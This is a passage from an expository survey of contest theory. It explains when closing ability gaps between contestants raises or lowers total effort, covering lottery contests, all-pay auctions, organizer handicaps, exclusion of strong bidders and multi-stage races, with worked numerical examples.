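So far a gap has meant a known lead added to each side's output. *Simple equilibria in general contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2022) instead considers two contestants whose exact skills nobody knows, and finds that more heterogeneity can increase effort. Each contestant's skill is drawn from a known distribution, and skill and effort may combine in almost any way. Even when the two distributions differ, there is an equilibrium in which both contestants exert the same effort. Each contestant's gain from slightly more effort then depends on how likely the two are to have equal skill, and on how much that extra effort can make up for a rival's slightly higher skill at each level where their skills could be equal.

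In one example from Bastani and colleagues, output is skill plus effort. The first contestant's skill averages 0.75, but low values are much more common than high ones. The second's is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1, so it also averages 0.75. Shifting the second contestant's range down by about 0.06 makes the averages unequal but raises effort from 0.499 to 0.543, because the two contestants more often have the same skill. By their formula, shifting the range up by the same amount would lower effort to about 0.46. Equal averages don't maximize effort in this example because they don't make a tie in skill most likely.

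More uncertainty about one contestant's skill can have a similar effect, even if average skills stay the same. In another additive example, both contestants have an average skill of 1, and widening the possible range for one of them from 0.5–1.5 to 0–2 raises effort from 0.38 to 0.43. Bastani and colleagues suggest that an employer might therefore gain from mixing experienced workers with newcomers whose skills are harder to predict. The advice depends heavily on the shape of the skill distributions, which an employer would rarely know.

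Their examples in which output is skill multiplied by effort do less to weaken the case for leveling. In one example, two contestants' skills follow normal distributions with equal spread and an average of 0.5. Raising one contestant's average to 1.5 increases each side's effort from 0.38 to 0.47, even though it opens a gap. But the change also makes the pair more skilled overall, and skill makes effort more productive. With both contestants averaging 1, the same formula gives an effort of 0.53, so the unequal match still produces less effort than an equal match with the same average skill. If the weaker contestant's average then also rose to 1.5, each side's effort would rise from 0.47 to 0.65.

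## The result depends on how the gap is closed

When the laggard's unit cost fell from 4 to 1 in the lottery example, total effort rose from 0.20 to 0.50, but the average unit cost also fell. The discouragement effect concerns only the gap. Testing it requires changing the gap while keeping the general level of ability the same, and there is more than one way to do that.

The main theoretical challenge to the discouragement effect, by Drugov and Ryvkin, rests on this problem. Their paper circulated from 2020 and appeared in the *Review of Economic Design* in 2025. They conclude that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in single-round contests. They reject the general argument that leveling never reduces effort and that fairness and efficiency therefore never conflict. They don't claim that gaps usually raise effort, and they accept that a model with a discouragement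 effect may describe reality well, or that a gap may discourage people for psychological reasons that the standard models leave out.

They call whatever makes a contestant stronger its "type", and they sort contest models by what happens when two equal contestants both become stronger by the same amount. If their efforts stay the same, the model has relative types. If their efforts change, it has absolute types.

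### When only the comparison matters

A noisy tournament in which one side has a lead has relative types, because giving both sides 20 extra units of output doesn't change either side's chance of winning. A lottery contest in which ability multiplies effort also has relative types. In the version that *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* analyzes, two equally able contestants each supply effort worth a quarter of the prize, however able they are.

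With relative types, a wider gap has a clear meaning. Drugov and Ryvkin call one pair of contestants "surely more heterogeneous" than another if its stronger member is at least as strong, its weaker member is at least as weak, and the pairs are not identical. They show that any such widening lowers total effort if effort has a single peak where the contestants are level, and raises it if effort has a single low point there. The direction does not depend on which contestant changes. For instance, in the earlier tournament where luck had a single peak at zero, removing a 20-unit lead doubles total effort whether the laggard gains 20 units or the leader loses them.

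In their example of a gap that raises effort, a tournament contestant's strength makes its own effort count for more and its rival's count for less. As in the earlier tournaments, suppose the prize is worth 800, supplying x units of effort costs x²/2, and luck is equally likely to favor either side by any amount up to 40 units. If the leader is twice as strong as the laggard, each unit of the leader's effort counts as two and each unit of the laggard's counts as half.

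With flat luck, one more counted unit raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1/80, which is worth 10, however close the contest is. Another unit of effort is therefore worth 20 to the leader and 5 to the laggard. Since the next unit costs about x, the leader supplies 20 units and the laggard 5, for a total of 25. When the two are level, each supplies 10, for a total of 20. So closing the gap cuts total effort by a fifth. It also cuts total spending, from 212.5 to 100. In general, if the leader is τ times as strong, total effort is

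10·(τ + 1/τ)

which is lowest when τ = 1.

With flat luck, a lopsided contest doesn't carry its usual penalty, because a counted unit of effort is worth as much to a leader who will almost certainly win as it would be in an even contest. Strength then matters only through how much each unit of effort counts, and doubling that for the leader adds more to total effort than halving it for the laggard takes away. The effect disappears under a slightly different assumption. If each unit of the leader's effort counted as 1.5 and each unit of the laggard's as 0.5, they would supply 15 and 5, the same total of 20 as two equal contestants. If costs also rose faster, as x³/30, they would supply about 12.2 and 7.1, for a total of 19.3, and the gap would lower effort again. Drugov and Ryvkin also include an example of this last kind.

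The example proves that a gap in ability can raise effort, but it rests on special assumptions. One is that the difference between the two sides' luck is uniformly distributed. Earlier papers often assumed this because it is easy to work with, but two independent draws of luck from the same distribution cannot produce it. Another is that one side's strength reduces what the other side's work achieves, which is not true in many contests.

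Drugov and Ryvkin also question the usual explanation for the discouragement effect, which is that both contestants reduce their effort. They show that in most models with relative types, a small gap raises one contestant's effort by about as much as it lowers the other's, though total effort can still fall.

### When total effort follows an average

In a lottery contest, unit costs of effort are absolute types, since two equal contestants both do more when their unit cost falls. For such types, Drugov and Ryvkin prove that for any two unequal contestants there is exactly one common strength at which two equal contestants would supply the same total effort. This strength lies between the two original ones and behaves like an average of them, though the kind of average depends on the model.

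In the lottery contest with constant unit costs, total effort is V/(c1 + c2), so it depends only on the average of the two costs. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the costs are 1 for the leader and 3 for the laggard. The leader supplies 0.1875 units of effort and the laggard 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. If both costs are 2 instead, each contestant supplies 0.125, and total effort is still 0.25 because the laggard's increase exactly offsets the leader's decrease.

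An economist could equally hold average ability fixed, where ability is the inverse of unit cost, or the effort a contestant gets per unit of money. The leader's ability is then 1 and the laggard's is 1/3, so the average is 2/3. Two contestants with that ability each have a unit cost of 1.5, and their total effort is 0.33, so leveling this way raises total effort by a third. The table shows these and other ways of leveling the same contest.

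| How the contest becomes level | Common unit cost | Total effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not leveled (costs of 1 and 3) | – | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Laggard rises to the leader's ability | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average ability stays the same | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average unit cost stays the same | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Leader drops to the laggard's ability | 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

For the same contest, one could correctly cite the third row to show that leveling raises effort or the fourth to show that it has no effect. Drugov and Ryvkin's theorem generalizes this. Leveling raises total effort if the average that stays fixed gives more weight to the stronger contestant than the model's own average does, and lowers it if the fixed average gives less. They show that averages of both kinds always exist for a large family of models, including the lottery contest.

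The average that determines total effort can differ from the one that applies to unit costs in a lottery contest. In another of their examples, each contestant starts with an even chance of winning, and its share of total effort improves that chance by an amount that depends on its type. Every unit of effort costs 1. Both contestants supply the same effort, and total effort is a quarter of the sum of their types. With types of 0.8 and 0.4, total effort is 0.30, and it stays the same if both types become 0.6. If both types instead become 0.53, which preserves the average of their inverses, total effort falls to 0.27, even though the same kind of leveling left it unchanged in the lottery contest.

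Total spending depends only on the ratio of the costs, so the last column of the table is the same whichever average stays fixed. When effort is measured in money, the lottery contest therefore has relative types, and leveling the costs raises spending however it is done. Whether the contestants also do more research depends on the costs they end up with.

Spending is less predictable when the contestants differ in how much they value the prize. Suppose every unit of effort costs 1, and one side values the prize at 300 and the other at 100. In a lottery contest, they spend 75 in total. If both valued it at 200, they would spend 100, but if the higher valuation fell to 100, they would spend only 50.

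### Leveling up and leveling down

Leveling up and leveling down both make for a closer finish, but in a lottery contest they move total effort in opposite directions.

In the base example, with unit costs of 1 and 4, suppose that the leader's cost rises to 4 instead of the laggard's falling to 1. The leader's effort falls from 0.16 to 0.0625, because each unit now costs four times as much. The laggard's effort rises from 0.04 to 0.0625, because it has a weaker rival. Total effort falls from 0.20 to 0.125, but total spending rises from 0.32 to 0.50. In an arms race with these numbers, sabotaging the leader's factories would reduce the total number of weapons but increase total military spending.

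An all-pay auction responds differently. The table below compares the two contests, with a prize of 1.

| Unit costs | Total effort, lottery | Total spending, lottery | Total effort, all-pay | Total spending, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 (leveling up) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 4 (leveling down) | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Weakening the leader raises total effort in the all-pay auction. The leader's effort depends on the most effort the laggard would be willing to exert, so it averages 1/8 whether the leader's unit cost is 1 or 4. The laggard, however, stays out three quarters of the time when that cost is 1 and always competes when it is 4. More generally, total effort in the all-pay auction rises if the two unit costs are made equal at any level between their original values. Drugov and Ryvkin limit their analysis to contests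 in which neither side randomizes its effort, which excludes the all-pay auction, so their objection does not apply to this result.

An organizer can also handicap the leader without making it less able. Suppose the judges of the lottery contest count each unit of the leader's effort as a quarter of a unit, while its cost stays at 1. The odds are now even, and each side spends 0.25. The leader exerts 0.25 units of effort and the laggard 0.0625, so total effort is 0.31. It was 0.20 before the handicap, and raising the leader's actual cost to 4 would have reduced it to 0.125. Total spending is the same in all three even contests, but biased judging produces much more effort than raising the leader's cost.

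According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Mealem and Nitzan call this kind of rule "overt discrimination" in their survey. Changing how much the contestants value winning is "direct discrimination", and changing how sensitive the outcome is to effort is "covert discrimination". The fourth method in their list, giving one side a head start, does not multiply effort and needs separate treatment.

### When each unit of effort costs more than the last

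So far, each unit of effort in the lottery contest has cost a contestant the same as the one before. In practice, each additional unit often costs more. A laboratory, for example, hires the best available engineers first, and its staff get tired. In *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, Ryvkin (2013) studied how ability gaps affect total effort when these costs rise and average ability stays fixed. He focuses on a fixed average because raising everyone's ability may be too expensive, while a sports league can transfer resources between teams and a manager can sort employees into groups of similar ability. Economists who study sport generally agree that, for a given average ability, a more even league is better.

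Ryvkin found that leveling contestants' abilities can lower total effort. More variation in ability raises total effort if costs are "not too steep" and lowers it if they are steep enough. This is true whether or not the contestants know each other's abilities.

Ryvkin's method works for small gaps. It starts from an even contest and approximates how total effort changes as abilities spread out. Earlier studies used a linear approximation, in which a spread around a fixed average has no effect on total effort because the contestants' responses cancel out. Ryvkin added the next term, which depends on the variance of abilities. The variance grows with the square of the gap, so halving a small gap reduces its effect on effort to a quarter, and the effects he describes are slight when the contestants are nearly equal.

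The lottery contest shows how rising costs can reverse the usual result. Suppose the leader pays x²/2 for x units of effort and the laggard pays three times as much, so their cost factors are 1 and 3. Solving the first-order conditions as before gives a total effort of

√V/(c1·c2)^(1/4)

With a prize of 1, total effort is 0.76 before the gap is closed. Closing the gap while holding the average cost factor fixed makes both cost factors 2 and lowers total effort to 0.71, a drop of about 7%. With constant unit costs, the same change had no effect on total effort. Total spending still rises, from 0.23 to 0.25. If average ability is held fixed instead, both cost factors become 1.5 and total effort rises to 0.82. Whether total effort rises or falls therefore still depends on which average is held fixed.

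A gap in ability discourages effort less here because rising costs keep the contest close. With constant unit costs of 1 and 3, the leader supplies three times as much effort as the laggard and wins 75% of the time. With the rising costs, the leader supplies only 1.7 times as much and wins 63% of the time, so both contestants keep most of their incentive to try. The leader's low cost of effort also raises the total, and together the two supply more effort than two average contestants would.

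The leader can make up for a weaker rival only if it can expand its own effort. Suppose unit costs are constant again, but neither side can supply more than 0.125 units, perhaps because its staff is fixed. This is the extreme case of steep costs, because effort beyond the limit is impossible. Two contestants with unit costs of 2 both work up to the limit, for a total of 0.25. With costs of 1 and 3, the leader would like to do more but cannot, while the laggard cuts back to 0.079, so total effort falls to 0.204. In this case, closing the gap raises total effort even if the average cost stays the same.

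For two contestants in a lottery contest, one can state the dividing line exactly. Let each contestant's cost be its own cost factor times a common cost curve C(x), and let x be the effort that each would supply if they were equal. Write γ for x·C″(x)/C′(x), which is the percentage increase in the cost of the next unit when effort rises by 1%. A small gap that leaves the average cost factor unchanged raises total effort if

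x²·C‴(x)/C′(x) < 2γ(1 + γ)

and lowers it if the inequality goes the other way. The left side measures how sharply the increase in the cost of the next unit accelerates. With constant unit costs both sides are zero, which is why moving costs of 1 and 3 to 2 and 2 had no effect. If C(x) is x raised to any power above 1, the inequality always holds and a small gap raises effort. It fails when costs are nearly flat at first and then climb suddenly, as they do close to a limit on staff or equipment.

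In Sorokin and Matros's model, uncertainty about the rival's unit cost lowers expected effort under suppression, as in a lottery contest, but raises it under empowerment, as when knowledge leaks between rivals.

### Strengthening only the laggard

Strengthening the laggard and leaving the leader alone narrows the gap, but it also raises any ordinary average of their abilities. Drugov and Ryvkin split changes of this kind into a shift that makes both contestants stronger or weaker by the same amount and a change in the spread around their average.

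The share of the increase in effort attributed to the discouragement effect depends on whether the contestants are leveled at their average ability or their average unit cost. In the base example, the leader's ability is 1 and the laggard's is 1/4, and raising the laggard to the leader's ability increases total effort from 0.20 to 0.50. Leveling them at their average ability of 0.625 raises total effort to 0.31, and raising both from there to the leader's ability adds the remaining 0.19. The closer match then explains about three eighths of the increase. Leveling them at their average unit cost of 2.5 instead leaves total effort at 0.20, so the general improvement in ability explains the entire increase.

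That ambiguity matters for explaining why effort rose, but much less for predicting what will happen when a laggard catches up, because the prediction is 0.50 under both accounts. In models with absolute types where stronger contestants work harder, Drugov and Ryvkin assume that total effort rises with each contestant's strength, so strengthening the laggard raises total effort whatever average the model follows. The same holds in the lottery contest with quadratic costs, where total effort rises from 0.76 to 1 if the laggard's cost factor falls from 3 to 1.

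In models with relative types, total effort can fall when the laggard gets stronger. Suppose the laggard in the tournament with flat luck doubles its strength and draws level with the leader. Its own effort rises from 5 units to 10, but each unit of the leader's effort now counts for half as much. The leader's effort drops from 20 units to 10, so total effort falls from 25 units to 20.

By contrast, in the lottery contest with constant unit costs, any fall in the laggard's cost raises total effort, even when that cost is already below the rival's.

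## Three or more contestants

In a lottery contest with two contestants, any fall in the weaker contestant's unit cost raises total effort. With three, lowering the weakest contestant's unit cost may have no effect, because that contestant may not be competing.

### Total effort and who takes part

Suppose n contestants take part, with unit costs c1 to cn, for a prize worth V to each. Write X for total effort. Contestant i's first-order condition has the same form as before, except that its rivals' combined effort, X − xi, replaces the effort of a single rival:

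V·(X − xi)/X² = ci

Adding up all n conditions gives total effort:

X = (n − 1)V/(c1 + … + cn)

Rearranging the condition for one contestant gives its chance of winning:

pi = 1 − ci·X/V

Each contestant still spends V·pi(1 − pi), as in the two-contestant case. Since the chances sum to one, rent dissipation is

1 − (p1² + … + pn²)

Competition authorities use the same sum of squares, applied to market shares, to measure how concentrated an industry is. Contestants use up more of the prize when their chances of winning are more even, and n equal contestants use up 1 − 1/n of it.

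These formulas follow from the equilibrium that Stein derived and apply only to contestants who take part. For a contestant who has made no effort, the first small unit of effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1/X, which is worth V/X, so a contestant whose unit cost is V/X or more stays out. This cannot happen with two contestants, because a lone rival would cut its effort to almost nothing. With three, competition between the two strongest can keep X high enough that the third stays out.

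Suppose the prize is 1 and the contestants' unit costs are 1, 1.2 and 4. The first two contestants supply a total of 1/2.2, or about 0.455, units of effort. The third contestant stays out because its first bit of effort would bring an expected gain of 2.2 per unit but cost 4 per unit. If its unit cost falls from 4 to 2.2, it becomes almost twice as able, but nobody's effort changes. It enters the contest only if its unit cost falls below 2.2.

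Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009), in *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games*, give an example with four contestants. Three have costs of 2, 3 and 3.5, and the fourth takes part if its cost is 4 but not if it is 4.5, because the threshold is 4.25. The threshold is lower when there are more rivals. Against two rivals with a unit cost of 1, a contestant needs a cost below 2 to take part. Against three such rivals it needs a cost below 1.5, and against ten, below 1.11.

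Because of the threshold, closing the gap between two contestants can also make a third drop out. With costs of 1, 2 and 2.5, all three contestants compete, total effort is 0.36 and total spending is 0.51. If the second contestant's cost falls to 1, total effort rises to 0.50, but the third contestant drops out and total spending falls to 0.50.

With three or more contestants, leveling everyone at the average unit cost can lower total effort, though it has no effect in a two-contestant lottery. If the unit costs are 1, 1.2 and 4, the third contestant stays out and the other two supply 0.455 units of effort in total. Leveling all three at the average, about 2.07, reduces the total to 0.32. The third contestant's high cost did not hold total effort down while that contestant stayed out, but it raises the average that all three now share. Total spending still rises, from 0.50 to 0.67.

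### Why the leader may ease off

The table shows what happens as the third contestant's cost falls further, with the other two costs fixed at 1 and 1.2.

| Third contestant's cost | Leader's effort | Second's effort | Third's effort | Total effort | Total spending | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 4 | 0.248 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.496 | 55% |
| 1.8 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 50% |
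| 1.2 | 0.242 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.588 | 0.657 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.625 | 0.656 | 38% |

When the third contestant's cost falls to 1.2, total effort rises from 0.455 to 0.588, but the leader's effort drops from 0.248 to 0.242. The leader spends V·p(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning, and this amount peaks when p is one half. If a single rival catches up, p falls no lower than one half, but with three contestants it can fall further, which reduces the leader's spending. The second contestant starts with a chance below one half, so it reduces its effort as soon as the third enters.

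A leader with an 80% chance of winning would still try harder if a rival became stronger. A leader that already wins less than half the time, as in any close race among several firms, would try less hard. Total effort rises in both cases because a lower cost for any active contestant raises (n − 1)V/(c1 + … + cn), and it rises even when the change drives a weaker contestant out. Total spending, however, can fall. In the table it falls slightly as the third contestant's cost drops from 1.2 to 1, because the second contestant is now falling behind.

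*On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) proves that the peak at one half extends from the exact lottery formula to a wide class of lottery-like contests in which extra effort has constant or diminishing returns. In equilibrium, one can calculate each contestant's effort from its own chance of winning and the value it puts on the prize, without knowing anything else about its rivals.

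Adding a third contestant also changes tournaments with noise, where two contestants supply the same effort however large the lead. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, find that with three or more contestants and a single prize for the winner, stronger contestants try harder than weaker ones. If a strong and a weak contestant make equal efforts, extra effort helps each overtake the other equally often. It can also help them overtake somebody else, but that wins the prize only for a contestant who has already beaten the other one. The strong contestant is more often in that position, and so gains more from extra effort. If everyone except the last-placed contestant receives the same prize, weaker contestants try harder, because overtaking somebody else then matters only to a contestant who would otherwise come last, which is more often the weak one.

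### How far an organizer should level

Mealem and Nitzan note that golf, chess and polo use handicaps to even out the chances of winning. In a lottery contest, an organizer can do this by multiplying each contestant's effort by a weight before calculating the chances of winning. The weights that maximize total effort make the odds exactly even when there are two contestants, but not when there are more.

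Raising effort by 1% also raises weighted effort by 1%, so a contestant still spends V·pi(1 − pi), and the weights affect spending only through the chances of winning. Fu and Wu show that an organizer can produce any set of chances by choosing suitable weights. The organizer then has to divide up the chances to maximize the sum of V·pi(1 − pi)/ci.

Giving contestant i a slightly better chance raises its effort at a rate of V(1 − 2pi)/ci. At the best division, this rate must be the same for every active contestant, or the organizer could gain by moving a little of the chance from one to another. With two contestants, that requires a chance of one half each. With n active contestants, it gives

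pi = ½·[1 − (n − 2)·ci/(c1 + … + cn)]

So contestants with higher costs should still win less often. The table applies this to the contest with unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 4.

| Weights on effort | Chances of winning | Total effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1, 1, 1) | 55%, 45%, 0% | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| Full leveling (1, 1.2, 4) | 33% each | 0.463 | 0.67 |
| Most effort (1, 1.17, 2.82) | 42%, 40%, 18% | 0.481 | 0.63 |

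Full leveling goes too far because it gives the third contestant some chance of winning that would draw more effort if it went to the others. The third contestant has to pay 4 for each unit of effort, so the money it spends adds little to total effort. An organizer who cared about total spending instead of total effort would level completely, since equal chances of winning minimize the sum of their squares.

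Leaving the third contestant out would also lower total effort. When two contestants each have an even chance of winning, their spending is at its peak, so shifting a small chance from both of them to a third hardly reduces their spending, and the third begins to spend. Franke and colleagues proved in their working paper that whenever at least three contestants are available, the effort-maximizing rule keeps at least three active. Fu and Wu extend this result beyond the simple lottery and add that each contestant should then win less than half the time.

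*Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2013), the published article that followed the working paper, derives the best weights in closed form. In one example from the working paper, seven contestants have unit costs of 1 through 7. Without weights, only the two with the lowest costs would compete, for a total effort of 0.33. The best weights bring in two more and raise the total to 0.42, with winning chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The three weakest stay out because drawing effort from them would reduce the others' effort by more than it added.

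All of these weights favor the weak to some extent. Fu and Wu find that the best weights can instead favor the strong when effort has less influence on the outcome. They consider ten contestants who have the same cost of effort but value the prize at 2.9, 2.8 and so on down to 2.0. The chances of winning that maximize total effort run from about 17% for the strongest to 2% for the weakest, and they are the same for any Tullock contest with a power of 1 or less. With a power of 1, the organizer produces those chances by giving the weaker contestants slightly larger weights. With a power of 0.4, the strongest would win an unweighted contest about 11% of the time and the weakest about 9%. That is too even, so the organizer has to count the strongest contestant's effort more than three and a half times as heavily as the weakest's. With a power of 0.9, the seventh-strongest contestant gets the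 largest weight.

Fu and Wu suggest that this could be relevant to European football, where luck plays a large part and a rule against clubs spending more than they earn has favored big clubs. They do not test this analogy. They also construct a contest rule under which the strongest of the ten contestants should win least often, though this depends on a specially shaped relation between effort and the chance of winning.

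Head starts are a worse tool than weights in these contests. Fu and Wu prove that an organizer can always remove a contestant's head start and set that contestant's weight so that the contestant works harder and everyone's chance of winning stays the same. In an all-pay auction, head starts can be the better tool.

The best rule also depends on whose effort the organizer wants to maximize. The sponsor of a research competition, for example, might want to maximize the winner's average effort. Fu and Wu show that in this case only the two strongest contestants should compete, and the stronger of them should win more often.

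### Removing the strongest contestant

In an all-pay auction, an organizer may do best to exclude the strongest contestant. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) established this exclusion principle in *Rigging the lobbying process*, where a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to turn away the one who values the favor most.

Suppose three lobbyists value a favor at $100 million, $40 million and $38 million. In an all-pay auction whose contestants all have different valuations, only the two strongest compete. The third would have to outbid both of them for a prize it values less than the second lobbyist does, and the second only breaks even. If the two highest valuations are v1 and v2, total bids average

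(v1 + v2)·v2/(2·v1)

*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) uses this formula to examine the principle. Here it gives a total of $28 million. The strongest lobbyist bids $20 million on average. The second bids 40% of the time and averages $20 million when it bids, which adds $8 million. If the politician turns the strongest lobbyist away, the other two are almost evenly matched. The same formula, with 40 and 38 in place of 100 and 40, then gives about $37 million, or a third more.

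Excluding the strongest contestant raises total bids only if that contestant is far enough ahead and the next two are close together. If the other two value the favor at $40 million and $38 million, the strongest has to value it at more than about $47 million. If the top two value it at $100 million and $40 million, the third has to value it at more than about $31 million. The third contestant does not compete while the strongest is present, so strengthening the third has no effect on total bids until it overtakes the second. The range over which strengthening the third has no effect is therefore wider than in the lottery contest.

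Gale and Stegeman object that the principle depends on requiring the highest bidder to win. They propose a rule under which the strongest bidder wins only if its bid exceeds every other bid by a set margin. As long as the margin is smaller than the difference between the top two valuations, the strongest lobbyist adds the margin to its bid, and the others bid as before. In the example, the politician could set the margin at just under $60 million and collect almost $88 million. Under this rule, the politician never gains by excluding the strongest bidder. Exclusion is therefore a crude substitute for a handicap, useful mainly to an organizer who must treat all admitted bidders alike.

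Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that the exclusion principle does not apply to the lottery contest. With the same three valuations, all three lobbyists compete in a lottery and spend $32.6 million in total. If the strongest is excluded, the other two spend only $19.5 million.

This follows from the formula for contestant i's chance of winning, which is 1 − X/vi when each unit of effort costs 1. The chances of all active contestants must sum to one. The strongest lobbyist wins 67% of the time, so the other two have a combined chance of 33%. Once it leaves, their chances must rise to 100%, which can happen only if total effort, X, falls. The same argument applies to the removal of any active contestant. The other two spend more after the strongest lobbyist leaves, but not enough to replace what it spent. In the all-pay auction they can more than replace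 it, because the strongest lobbyist was keeping one of them out most of the time and the other out completely.

Fang's result applies when contestants value the prize differently but have the same unit cost of effort, so total effort equals total spending. If their unit costs differ instead, removing the leader from a lottery contest still lowers total effort but can raise total spending. With a prize of 1 and unit costs of 1, 4 and 4, the three contestants supply 0.22 units of effort and spend 0.37. Without the leader, the other two supply 0.125 units and spend 0.50.

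## Gaps that open and close during a race

When a race lasts for years, luck and earlier work open and close gaps between contestants of equal ability, and both can adjust their effort as their positions change. Each therefore works partly to win the prize and partly to improve their position for the rest of the race.

### Why the leader usually works harder

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies races in which progress depends on both effort and luck. In its main model, where only the gap between the two sides matters, the leader works harder than the follower and effort rises as the gap shrinks. In a second model, where each side's distance from the finish also matters, these results hold only under certain conditions.

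For example, suppose two equally able contestants fight a series of lottery contests, and a prize of 1 goes to whoever first gets two victories ahead. When they are level, each exerts 0.18 of effort in the next contest. When one is a victory ahead, the leader exerts 0.12 and the follower 0.03. Another win would give the leader the whole prize, but a win would only bring the follower back to level. Being level is worth 0.19, because the two would still have to fight over the prize. So the leader has 0.81 at stake and the follower 0.19. The follower behaves like the underdog in the one-shot lottery contest who valued the prize less.

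*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a patent race between two firms with two stages, which can be thought of as research and development. The first firm to finish both stages wins a prize of W. Each firm chooses a speed, p, its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, and pays c(p) per unit of time. Each increase in speed costs more than the last. Each firm can see how far its rival has got.

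Write V10 for the value of being one stage ahead, V01 for the value of being one stage behind, and V11 for the value to each firm when both have finished the first stage. A firm raises its speed until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected gain from a breakthrough. With the same subscripts on the speeds, the conditions are

c′(p10) = W − V10

c′(p01) = V11 − V01

c′(p11) = W − V11

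Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader is faster than the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. The follower speeds up because its next breakthrough now wins the prize instead of only drawing it level. The leader speeds up because being level is worth less to it than being ahead (V11 < V10), so it gains more by finishing.

The table gives a worked case with a prize of 1, a cost of p²/2, and no fixed costs or discounting.

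| Position | Speeds | Spending per unit of time | Expected spending to the end of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished stage one | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| One firm ahead | 0.38 and 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both have finished stage one | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

When the follower catches up, spending per unit of time more than quadruples. But expected spending over the rest of the race rises by only an eighth, because the race ends after an average of 0.75 units of time instead of 1.9. A race can therefore intensify in the sense that the rivals spend faster, without their total spending rising much.

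What happens when a gap first opens is less certain. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations where both firms stayed in the race, the firm that pulled ahead sped up and the other slowed down, as in the table. With large fixed costs or a small prize, the follower may drop out.

They also consider what happens if the leader licenses its first-stage result to the follower. The follower immediately draws level, which they conclude is bound to intensify competition. In the worked case, sharing the result without a fee would reduce the leader's profit by 0.29 and raise the follower's by 0.25. Combined profits would fall, so no license fee could make both firms better off.

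These races stay open because progress is uncertain. Grossman and Shapiro point out that progress was certain in an earlier model by Harris and Vickers, and all but one firm left at the outset. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) give two reasons a follower may still overtake the leader. Research may proceed in separate steps, so the firm favored in the current step can still lose its lead. Or firms may learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. *Racing Under Uncertainty* extends the 1987 model to contestants who may be unequal from the start, and finds a similar discouragement effect in some cases.

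### What losing the first battle does

*Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) uses a best-of-three contest to explain why American presidential candidates spend so heavily on the first states to vote. The candidates are equally strong, the prize is worth 1, and each state is a lottery contest. The model is small enough to solve completely by working backward from the last battle.

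If the score is one all, the third battle decides the race. Each candidate spends 1/4 and has an even chance of winning, so being level at that point is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each.

The candidate who is ahead going into the second battle gets the prize by winning it. If the front-runner loses, the race is tied, which is worth 1/4 to each candidate. The front-runner therefore has 3/4 at stake, while its rival, who gets nothing by losing, has 1/4 at stake. The front-runner spends 9/64 (0.14) and its rival spends 3/64 (0.05). The front-runner wins this battle three times in four, although the voters and the candidates' abilities have not changed. Being ahead is worth 43/64 and being behind is worth 1/64.

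The candidates therefore compete for the difference, 42/64, in the first battle, and each spends a quarter of that, or 0.16. The winner of the first battle takes the prize seven times in eight. Expected spending over the whole contest is 0.64, more than half of it on the first battle. If all three states voted on the same day, the candidates would spend 0.75, because neither could become discouraged partway through.

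Adding more states barely changes total spending when they vote in sequence. Klumpp and Polborn calculate that with 99 states, spending is still about 0.63 of the prize's value, but it reaches the full value if the states all vote at the same time.

Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, replace the lotteries with all-pay auctions, which makes the first battle even more important. At one all, two equal contestants spend the full value of the prize on average, so reaching that position is worth nothing. The loser of the first battle then has no reason to fight the second, and the winner wins it without effort. The two therefore spend the full value of the prize in the first battle.

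The laggard keeps fighting if each battle also carries a small prize of its own. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that in research this prize could be knowledge that makes the firm's other products cheaper to produce. Suppose the race is worth 1, each battle is worth another 0.1, and the winner needs at least three victories. Total effort in the next battle then depends on the gap as follows.

| Gap in victories | Total effort in the next battle | Laggard's chance of winning it |
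|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | – |
| One | 0.05 | 5% |
| Two or more | 0.10 | 50% |

At a gap of two, the next battle can't bring the contestants level, so both fight only for the 0.1. At a gap of one, the leader is also defending the prize for the race, and it outbids a laggard that still has only 0.1 to gain. Narrowing the gap from two victories to one therefore roughly halves effort, and then closing it raises effort twentyfold.

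Ability and position can also offset each other in this model, so closing a gap in ability raises effort only if it makes the race as a whole closer. Suppose there are no prizes for single battles and one contestant's unit cost is half the other's. The abler one needs four more victories and the other needs two. They are then evenly matched and on average spend the whole prize between them. If the less able contestant's cost falls to its rival's level, they stop competing, because the two are now equally able and that contestant is still two victories ahead.

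A trailing contestant may also fight back because losing is costly. In *From Custer to Thermopylae*, Gelder (2014) adds a penalty for losing and has contestants discount the future. The trailing contestant then makes a last stand, and the leader defends its lead when threatened.

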